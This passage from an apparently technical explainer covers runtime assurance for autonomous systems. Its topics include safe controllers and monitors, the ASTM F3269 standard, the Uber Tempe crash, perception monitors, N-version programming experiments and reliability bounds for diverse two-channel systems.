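Jäger and colleagues tried to reduce conservatism by giving a delivery robot two safe controllers. The robot has to stay within 1 m of its planned path. One controller drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster.

Whether either can recover also depends on how sharply the path bends. The team divided the possible bends into narrow ranges and calculated a recovery region for each range in advance, which took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. While driving, the robot estimates the bends ahead and counts a state as recoverable only if it lies in the regions for all of them. On a straight stretch, the robot can therefore ignore restrictions that apply only to sharp corners.

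The primary stays in control as long as at least one safe controller could recover from the predicted state. When none could, the last one that could have recovered takes over, and it may hand over to a faster one during the recovery. Using both safe controllers gave a small gain in an idealised simulation, where the primary strayed 0.44 m on average before the rule intervened, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when each was used alone.

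The team then injected faults into the primary, such as reversed steering, and compared different prediction lengths. A prediction one step ahead covers 0.05 seconds. These are the largest distances from the path in any of the tests:

| Prediction | Idealised simulation | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps | Not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
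| 10 steps | Not tested | 0.89 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps | Not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Predicting one step ahead was enough in the idealised simulation, as the proof implies, but on the real robot it allowed errors more than ten times the limit. The recovery regions came from a model that left out wheel slip, which is the same kind of problem as the wrong friction estimate in the braking example. Only the 15-step prediction kept the real robot within 1 m in every configuration, and the team found the number of steps by experiment. Jäger and colleagues propose adding wheel slip and motor delays to the model, so that a proof could supply the safety margin instead.

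In another test, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver controlled the robot on an urban test track, with a 12-step prediction. In three runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 m, and the safe controllers intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most. In the earlier tests on circular paths, the decision rule took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, of the 50 available in each control cycle.

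### What the aviation standard asks for

The standards organisation ASTM International has a standard for designs of this kind, written mainly for unmanned aircraft. The edition it lists as active is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard calls the primary the "complex function" and the safe controller the "recovery function". An appendix applies the standard to ground collision avoidance and classes the human pilot as the unassured part.

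The standard distinguishes the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which recovery begins. In the braking example, the wall is the bound and 52 m is the threshold. Its main requirements are that designers:

- develop the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the part that checks incoming data to the level of assurance that a safety assessment demands
- account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery
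- make sure that switching does not itself cause a harmful jolt
- work out where the design is effective, and use it only there
- detect and handle failures of the trusted components themselves.

Designers identify the conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and those in which a recovery function can deal with it. The design protects the aircraft only where the two overlap. ASTM calls this overlap "coverage", meaning a region of operating conditions, not the probability that a checker catches a failure.

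The standard recommends, but does not require, that designers prevent chattering and keep false alarms to an acceptable rate, which it leaves to each aircraft's specification. It also advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed primary. Meeting the standard therefore shows that designers have considered the right issues, but the aircraft's safety still depends on the figures they choose.

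### When to return control

ASTM requires the monitor to be able to return control to the primary, but notes that doing so may be impossible or undesirable. If the safe controller handed back control as soon as the system re-entered the recoverable set, the primary might immediately push it out again. Designers therefore make the condition for returning control to the primary stricter than the condition for letting the primary keep it. In the pendulum system, the safe controller takes over at an index of 1 and returns control only when the index falls below 0.1.

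A gap of this kind prevents chattering, but it depends only on the state of the machine. A car that has stopped in front of a wall is in a recoverable state, but the primary controller that failed to brake may be just as faulty as before. The proof still holds if control returns to the primary, because the rule will intervene again. But each intervention relies on the model, the sensors and the brakes, so every return to a faulty primary creates another chance for an error in one of them to cause a failure. The Therac-25 had a similar weakness, because operators could restart treatment with one key while the fault remained.

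A trusted controller can reasonably return control automatically when the cause of the takeover has probably passed. Auto GCAS does so as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground, since a distracted pilot is probably paying attention by then. The rover, by contrast, waits for a person to acknowledge a full stop. Dunlap and colleagues propose several levels of intervention for spacecraft. In ordinary operation, a filter makes brief corrections. After a fault or unexplained behaviour, the safe controller keeps control until a specified condition is met. As a last resort, the spacecraft points its solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at the Earth to avoid being lost.

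### When there is no safe state

The definition of the recoverable set requires the system to stay safe indefinitely, so the safe controller needs somewhere safe to take it. A car can usually stop, though stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it fly in circles over a safe area, which works only until the fuel runs out. Some orbits, however, keep a spacecraft at a safe distance from its neighbour without using any fuel.

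The pendulum has no such resting place if it must stay upright. It is safe only while the safe controller is balancing it, and it would fall if that controller, its sensors or its motor failed. In such systems the safe controller has to keep working for as long as the primary is out of action, which is much more demanding than applying the brakes once.

Safe states can also conflict. An aircraft may have one recovery function that avoids the ground and another that keeps it out of forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft might climb away from the ground and into forbidden airspace. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

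Finally, a change in the surroundings can make a safe state unreachable. If a lorry pulls out 30 m ahead of the car in the braking example and stops, the car leaves the recoverable set at once, even if the primary has made no mistake. Full braking would still reduce the speed of the collision from 20 m/s to about 14 m/s. To prevent the collision, the safe controller would have had to limit the car's speed in advance, treating every place where a lorry might pull out as if one were already there. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a different way to reduce unnecessary takeovers, in which the trusted and untrusted sides cooperate to perceive the surroundings.

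## Can a checker be trusted if it must perceive the world?

In the braking example, the decision rule takes the distance to the wall as an input, and its proof assumes that this distance is correct. If the sensors wrongly report a clear road, the rule does not intervene, and the car hits the wall at full speed even though the rule contains no mistake.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide a machine's model of the world into two parts. The domain model describes how things behave, such as how hard a car can brake and how fast a pedestrian can walk. The local model describes the machine's current surroundings, including the road layout and the positions of other road users. Engineers can write the domain model by hand and verify a checker that uses it. But in a self-driving car, machine learning usually builds the local model from camera, radar and lidar data. A checker that relies on this model tests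 each planned movement only against the objects the model contains, so it cannot protect a pedestrian whom the perception software has missed.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system *assuredly guarded* if its checkers use no machine learning and engineers have strong evidence for the checkers' design. The unmanned aircraft confined to a set volume of airspace is one example, because its checker needs only a position from conventional navigation. They call a system *unassuredly guarded* if its checkers depend on machine learning, usually for perception. The main example is a self-driving car, because a checker that checks all its actions has to locate pedestrians and read traffic lights.

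Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. A driverless shuttle bus that shares the road with pedestrians needs sophisticated perception, but one with its own isolated track does not.

### Eight architectures

Bloomfield and Rushby describe eight architectures for such systems. In all of them, learned perception builds a local model and a learned action system plans from it. Designers can add two kinds of checker. An action checker is a conventional program that tests the planned actions against a local model built by learned perception. A backup checker relies on conventional sensing alone and overrides the primary system in an emergency, for example by braking.

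| | Arrangement | Assured part | What the checker shares with the primary | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No checker | None | Not applicable | Any dangerous error in perception or planning |
| 2 | Backup checker | The backup | No learned perception and no local model | Hazards that the backup cannot detect or resolve |
| 3 | Action checker | None, because only the checker's rules are verifiable | The entire local model | Dangers missing from the model |
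| 4 | Action checker and backup | The backup | The action checker shares the model, the backup does not | Dangers missing from the model that the backup cannot handle either |
| 5 | Action checker with its own learned perception | None | No local model, but possibly the sensors | Unsafe actions near objects that the checker's own perception misses |
| 6 | Action checker, with several different perception systems building one model | The whole system, but only weakly | The combined model | Objects that all the perception systems misread, and mistakes in combining their results |
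| 7 | Architecture 6 with a backup | The backup | As in 4 | As in 4, but probably less often |
| 8 | Architecture 7 with several specialised backups | The backups and the detector that selects one | As in 4 | Hazards that the selected backup cannot handle, and wrong selections |

Strong assurance is possible only for architectures 2, 4, 7 and 8, and in each case it comes from the backup. The ranking reflects what engineers can justify, which may differ from how often the car would crash. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby expect the second perception system in architecture 5 to improve safety, but they rate the design no higher than architecture 3 because nobody can show that the system's local model is accurate.

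Each backup in architecture 8 of *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suits a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might work well in dense traffic, while cameras that look further ahead could slow the car more gently on a motorway. Running all the backups at once might raise too many false alarms, so a detector selects the right one for the conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this detector will probably need machine learning, though they consider its task simple enough to justify some confidence. Even their most elaborate design may therefore place some trust in a learned component.

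### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, tracked her until the car hit her, and reported no sensor failures.

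The system combined data from its cameras, radar and lidar through a priority scheme that favoured some sensors and the most recent observations. It predicted an object's path from its classification. For instance, it generally predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane, and it treated an object classified as "other" as stationary. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the classification changed. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

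| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
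| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane |

A few successive positions would have shown that she was walking across the road. Because the system kept discarding them, it placed her outside the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. An action checker using the same local model would have approved the car's movements until then.

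When the system finally recognised the emergency, it did not brake, because Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in such cases. Engineers were worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. At that rate, it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. The design relied on the human operator to intervene, but she was looking down until about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

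The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. With this system active, the car would have resembled architecture 2, although an ordinary driver aid lacks the strong evidence Bloomfield and Rushby require for a backup.

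The companies had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that Uber fixed both problems after the crash. Uber also stopped discarding earlier positions and removed the one-second delay. The company reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

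Bloomfield and Rushby call Uber's method of combining sensors particularly poor. They note that better methods are now in use, but say nobody knows how to assure them. They suggest reversing the usual process, so that the local model predicts what the sensors should report next and large errors trigger a closer look. If a vehicle ahead suddenly vanishes, for example, the system might infer that a white lorry, invisible against the clouds, has moved in front of it. Such a system would build on its earlier information about an object. Bloomfield and Rushby still expect the evidence for its learned parts to be weak.

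### Giving the checker an easier task

A car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) used this idea to build a checker that detects obstacles without machine learning. They reviewed four fatal crashes with published investigations. In three, the automated system had failed to detect a large object in its path. In the fourth, it had ignored a pedestrian because its classification of the pedestrian kept changing.

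Their checker groups lidar points by their geometry. By analysing the algorithm, they established that it always detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

y ≥ ax + b

where *a* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. This condition gives the car a maximum safe speed. Suppose it guarantees that the checker detects a 10-centimetre obstacle from 40 m away. The car in the braking example decelerates at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second, so it can stop within 40 m only if it is travelling at no more than about 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). The speed limit is part of the guarantee.

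The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a person walking into the car's path, as happened in Tempe. The checker might well detect the person and brake, but the proof does not establish that the car will stop in time.

Because the checker is simple, it also cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in. It treats everything in view as a possible collision, and its only response is a full stop. *Synergistic Simplex* proposes two remedies. One is to send the primary the constraint its plan violates so that it can generate a new plan. The checker tests the new plan too and stops the car if that plan also fails, so the proof still holds.

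The other remedy lets the checker use the primary's learned lane detector. The car then brakes for obstacles in its own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. The safety proof covers this only if the lane detector and the primary's obstacle detector do not feed data to each other. The checker must not use anything that feeds the obstacle detector, because a single fault could then corrupt both.

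Using the lane detector makes the checker weaker when both detectors fail. Suppose each faulty detector has a 50% chance of causing an unsafe action, and a lane fault has a 50% chance of misleading the checker. If both detectors fail, the probability of an unsafe action is 75% with no checker, 50% with the original checker and 62.5% with the checker that uses the lane detector. *Synergistic Simplex* defends the change by arguing that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. However, its definition of independence covers only data flow between functions. Two detectors that use the same camera can therefore count as independent, although low sun might make both fail.

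### What an unassured middle layer adds

Nuclear power stations have long used intermediate layers to avoid crude interventions. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, they usually have three systems:

- The control system runs the plant efficiently and safely in normal operation.
- The limitation system intervenes to keep the plant within safe limits while it continues to generate power.
- The shutdown system stops the reactor if safety limits are exceeded.

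Engineers build all three carefully, but the safety guarantee comes from the shutdown system. The limitation system almost certainly reduces the number of demands on the shutdown system, which is useful because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive.

The accident rate is the rate of demands on the shutdown system multiplied by its probability of failure on demand (pfd). If a plant makes one demand a year and the pfd is 10⁻⁴, the expected rate is one accident in 10,000 years. A limitation system that prevented nine out of ten demands would reduce this to one in 100,000 years, but only if the remaining demands were no harder for the shutdown system to handle than the ones it prevented. They may well be harder, so engineers can claim fewer shutdowns but cannot simply claim a tenfold improvement in safety.

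Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same arrangement for cars. Suppose the primary identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. An emergency backup would register only an obstruction and brake hard. A middle layer with its own learned perception could notice an unidentified object earlier and change lanes as a precaution. Nobody needs to prove that this layer is safe, because the backup remains in place if the layer fails. The safety argument requires only that the middle layer makes emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable. Engineers can measure that in ordinary driving, unlike a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which they cannot test for.

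A middle layer between the primary system and the backup works only if it does not make the primary's mistakes. Several proposed middle layers, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, check actions against the primary's model of its surroundings. If a pedestrian is missing from that model, the middle layer will miss the pedestrian too, and only the backup can catch the error. Designers also have to develop the layers together. Otherwise the primary might choose a safe manoeuvre that triggers the backup, or avoid good manoeuvres because the backup is too sensitive.

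### Monitors for learned perception

Engineers can also monitor the perception software itself and reject results that are likely to be wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort such monitors into three types:

- **Operational design domain (ODD) monitors** check whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for.
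- **Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors** check whether an input differs too much from the training data.
- **Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors** examine the network's internal activity or output for signs that it has made a mistake.

The team tested one monitor of each type on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD monitor checked that the aircraft's position and orientation were within the limits for a normal approach. The OOD monitor measured four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The OMS monitor compared the network's internal activity with the activity recorded during correct detections.

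The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. The middle three columns are percentages of all the images, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
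| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors but rejected about 41% of all images. The error rate among accepted images was 17.7%, only slightly lower than the 20.2% or so expected from rejecting the same number at random. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. They chose a small network and a deliberately simple OOD monitor to illustrate the categories, so better methods may achieve more.

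They also corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise and other effects. With the mildest noise, the network failed on 31.9% of images. The OOD monitor caught all these errors, but it also rejected nearly all the correct results. The OMS monitor caught only about an eighth of the errors. It depends on the network's internal activity, which the noise also disturbs.

Each type of monitor misses some errors. An ODD monitor cannot detect a network's mistakes in permitted conditions. This ODD monitor also had no information about weather or lighting. An OOD monitor misses errors on images that resemble the training data. OMS monitors are meant to catch those errors, but they can miss them when the network's activity looks normal.

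Engineers would prefer to monitor a precise rule, such as "a robot holding an object does not drop it before reaching the box", but it is difficult to define "holding" in terms of the numbers inside a neural network. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes writing such specifications as an open challenge.

A monitor also has to give its warning in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify a response and a deadline for every condition they monitor, because detection is useless once safe intervention is impossible. In Tempe, the system recognised the danger too late to avoid the collision within its own braking limits.

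### How much trust to place in learned components

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches to these problems. One is the dependability perspective, which in its pure form means placing no trust in learned components and relying on external checks. The other is the trustworthiness perspective, which means seeking evidence that the learned components are themselves safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, defend the dependability perspective as "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". External checks avoid several difficulties in showing that a network itself is safe. Testing cannot provide enough evidence for the most critical systems, and engineers do not understand trained networks well enough to make up for the shortfall. Tiny changes to an image, or small stickers on a traffic sign, can make a network misread it. Methods that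 guarantee resistance to such changes have worked only for relatively simple networks, and a network that resists them may still be consistently wrong.

The strongest argument for the trustworthiness perspective is that simple checkers miss many hazards and handle others badly. Emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision. The American Automobile Association found that current systems were somewhat effective at preventing rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. San Francisco has reported dozens of cases in which robotaxis obstructed emergency services, a hazard that no collision detector addresses. Learned perception could recognise more dangers, and early enough for a gentle response. False alarms also create pressure to weaken a checker, as Uber did when it delayed emergency braking.

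Supporters of this approach still have to provide evidence for the learned component. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) drew up a template for making this case for a learned sensor. It uses results from real and simulated trials, and evidence about the training data and development process. Engineers must also list specific reasons for doubting each claim and answer them. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the data a weak point because training sets are so large that developers often use another AI system to label them.

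Bloomfield and Rushby also reply to the complaint about crude checkers. Accidents can develop in many ways, but at the last second there are few possible responses, essentially braking or swerving. A set of simple checkers might therefore be enough if engineers could show that it always chose the right response. But they acknowledge that perception is difficult without AI and that a checker may need AI too.

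Whether a checker should rely on learned perception depends on the hazard. If a conventional sensor can detect the danger in time, as with an aircraft leaving its permitted airspace, there is little reason to rely on learned perception for safety. But if a car has to judge whether a cyclist is about to turn, a simple checker may not recognise the danger until it is too late. The car's safety then depends on the learned component, whether or not engineers acknowledge this in the safety argument. If the evidence for that component is too weak, they can still restrict the task, for instance by lowering the car's speed or keeping it away from cyclists.

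## How much safety do two different channels give when either can act?

The Sizewell B nuclear power station has two protection systems in a one-out-of-two (1oo2) arrangement, so the plant is unprotected only if both fail to respond to the same dangerous condition. The Primary Protection System runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and works around broken parts. The Secondary Protection System is hard-wired, does far less and needs no software.

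The primary system's original target was a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the regulator later accepted 10⁻³. The two systems together needed 10⁻⁷. With a primary at 10⁻³, the secondary may fail on no more than one in 10,000 of the demands on which the primary fails. Testing the secondary on ordinary demands would not establish this, because the demands on which the primary fails may be unusually hard for the secondary too.

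### Do separately written programs fail independently?

If two channels failed independently, engineers could multiply their probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) to get the probability that both fail. Two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands would then fail together once in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986) directly tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

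Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a carefully checked reference program. They estimated that a million such cases would take about 20 years to arise in service.

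The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 cases. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code blog, 2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared ones affected students at both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes does when a computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed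 in all 37 of those cases.

The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other problems. Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification and AI coding agents in place of the students. Of 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 tests. Of these programs, 27 had no failures in a million cases. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

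These 21 programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same cases. Most of the 121 pairs combined different agents, and many combined different programming languages. The specification in effect requires the smallest circle that contains three points. The most common mistake, made by many of the programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

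Diversity still helped on average in both experiments. Knight and Leveson also calculated how every possible trio of their programs would perform under majority voting. Littlewood and colleagues report that the trios were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some trios were worse than some single programs. In the 2026 experiment, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. More than half of the 387 came from one very bad program, which any two good ones could outvote. Voting could not remove the circle mistake when two programs in a trio shared it.

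Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, conclude from such experiments that diversity typically reduces the probability of failure on demand (pfd) by a factor of ten to a hundred. This is a good reason to build a second channel, but the figure is an average over many systems, so an assessor can't assume it holds for the particular system being assessed.

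### Why some demands defeat both channels

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even when their authors have no contact. Their model starts from all the programs that developers might write for a task. The difficulty of a demand *x*, written θ(*x*), is the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on *x*. If two teams work separately, their programs fail independently on any particular demand, so the probability that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². But nobody knows which demand will come next. Averaged over the demands of real operation, the probability is

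P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over demands and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from one demand to another. The term (E[θ])² is the result of simple multiplication. The variance is zero if all demands are equally difficult and positive otherwise. When it is positive, programs written separately fail together more often than multiplication predicts.

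Suppose half of all demands are easy and half are hard:

| | Easy demands | Hard demands | All demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A fails | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Channel B fails | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Both fail | 0.0001% | 0.0361% | 0.0181% |

Channels A and B each have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01. The probability that both fail on the same demand is 0.000181, almost twice the 0.0001 expected if their failures were independent. If A fails on a demand, there is a 95% probability that the demand is hard, which raises the probability that B also fails from 1% to 1.81%.

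The error can be much larger. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which 99% of demands never cause a failure, while the rest would cause between 10% and 70% of the programs that developers might write to fail. A single program has a pfd of 0.0058. Multiplying the two pfds gives 0.0000336 for a pair, but the true value is 0.0037, about 110 times as high, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

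Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or test procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

pfd of the system = pfd of A × pfd of B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

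The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods and negative if different demands are. Suppose the demands in the table that are hard for A were the easy ones for B. The probability that both channels fail would then be 0.001 × 0.019, or 0.000019, on every demand, which is about five times lower than independence predicts.

Designers can try to achieve a negative covariance by forcing the teams to work differently, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming one for a real system. Using different sensors, such as temperature in one channel and pressure in the other, reduces the chance that both lose their measurements at once, but the programmers of both channels may still find the same demands hard. A method very different from the best one may also produce such unreliable programs that two channels built by the best method would have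 been safer.

Assessors also cannot measure the covariance for a new system, because they would need many versions built by each method and a project normally has one of each. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002) report in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* that research has found no simple upper limit on the correlation. Assessors therefore have to evaluate the pair as a whole, which again requires millions of tests. Recording which channels failed in each test provides more information, but to use it assessors must first state a belief about the linked probabilities that A fails, that B fails and that both fail.

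The covariance may also change during a system's life. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that detects attacks on computer networks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of about 170,000 test sessions that it had previously classified correctly. If such a network were one of two channels, retraining could improve its average performance but make it worse on the demands on which the other channel fails. Bloomfield and colleagues raise this possibility for a car that measures distance with both a camera and lidar, though they did not test it.

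### A second channel that may be perfect

Two ordinary channels are difficult to assess together because the failures of both depend on the demand. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this difficulty by asking how likely it is that the simpler channel can fail at all. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B in the early 1990s, in which one of them took part. The primary system's software was too complex for anyone to claim that it was free of faults, but the secondary system was simple enough for that claim to be plausible.

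A channel is called perfect if its design will never cause a critical failure, however long it operates. Perfection is weaker than correctness, since a perfect channel may still violate some detailed requirement. The definition also excludes failures caused by hardware wearing out or breaking, which engineers treat separately. A possibly perfect channel has a probability of imperfection (pnp), the chance that it contains at least one fault that could cause a critical failure.

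Let p_A be the pfd of the complex channel A and p_B the pnp of the simple channel B, and suppose for now that both are known. On any demand, there are four possibilities:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | Safe, because A acts | Safe, because A acts |
| **A fails** | Safe, because B acts | Possibly unsafe |

The system can fail only in the bottom right-hand case, so

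P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

The sign is ≤ because an imperfect B would still respond correctly to many demands. Littlewood and Rushby ignore this benefit and assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. By the ordinary rule for the probability of two events,

P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × p_B

Learning that B is imperfect provides no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, because p_A is already known. The first factor on the right is therefore simply p_A, and

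P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) illustrate this kind of independence with two urns. One urn holds every possible demand, and the black balls are demands on which A fails. The other holds every program that the developers of B might have produced, and the black balls are the faulty ones. One ball is drawn from each urn, and neither draw affects the other. With two ordinary channels, a single ball from the urn of demands determines whether A and B each fail, so their failures may not be independent.

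In the example of easy and hard demands, suppose B now has a 1% probability of being imperfect, instead of a 1% probability of failing on a demand. If A fails, there is still a 95% probability that the demand is hard. But B's design was complete before the demand arose, so the probability that it contains a fault remains 1%. The probability that both channels fail is therefore at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, although the same product was too optimistic for two ordinary channels.

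A pnp of 1% is much harder to justify than a pfd of 1%, because a channel with one fault that causes a failure every million demands has an excellent pfd but is still imperfect. The bound is also an average. If engineers built 100 such systems, they could expect 99 never to have a failure caused by their design, and one, which nobody could identify in advance, to fail at most as often as A would alone.

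The argument holds only if the two channels share almost nothing and channel B can act without anyone's consent. Littlewood and Rushby also derive a version for monitors, which can only raise an alarm.

### Adding the assessor's doubts

In practice, nobody knows p_A or p_B. Assessors have beliefs about them, and one belief may affect the other. For example, if A fails during testing, an assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so trust B less as well.

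Suppose an assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to have understood the problem well or badly. If they understood it well, p_A is 0.0001 and p_B is 0.001. If they understood it badly, p_A is 0.0019 and p_B is 0.019. The averages are 0.001 for p_A and 0.01 for p_B, and their product is 0.00001. But the average of the two products is 0.0000181. Multiplying the averages is too optimistic for the same mathematical reason as before, although the variation is now in the assessor's knowledge rather than in the demands.

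Littlewood and Rushby argue that only causes common to both channels, such as a shared mechanism or a misunderstood requirement, are a sound reason for linking the two beliefs. They collect all these causes in a single term, C, the assessor's probability that such a common cause exists. If it does, they assume the worst, that A is certain to fail and B is certain to be imperfect, so the system fails on every demand. This gives

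P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A) × P(B)

where P(A) is the assessor's probability that A fails on the next demand and P(B) the assessor's probability that B is imperfect. The first row below is Littlewood and Rushby's own example. The others combine more favourable figures that they also consider plausible:

| C | P(A) | P(B) | Bound on the system's pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
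| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

When C is 10⁻⁵, making the product of the two channels a thousand times smaller only halves the bound. The bound in the last row is still slightly above the 10⁻⁷ needed for Sizewell B, and more than a hundred times the 10⁻⁹ required for the UK EPR.

The value 10⁻⁵ comes from British practice, where assessors often apply a claim limit, a figure below which they will not accept any claim, however good the evidence looks. The limit is commonly 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a whole system, and guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby think that a 1oo2 system could justify a C as low as 10⁻⁷ for true common causes, but they use 10⁻⁵ so that C also covers any remaining link between the assessor's beliefs about A and B. Littlewood and colleagues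 describe these limits as rules of thumb that an industry agrees are cautious enough, perhaps without a solid scientific basis. At least half of the result in the first two rows of the table therefore comes from a convention.

Common causes of failure are a practical concern. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from its angle-of-attack data. Airbus uses diverse software for flight control, but this algorithm had no diverse backup. Littlewood and Rushby point out that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse design.

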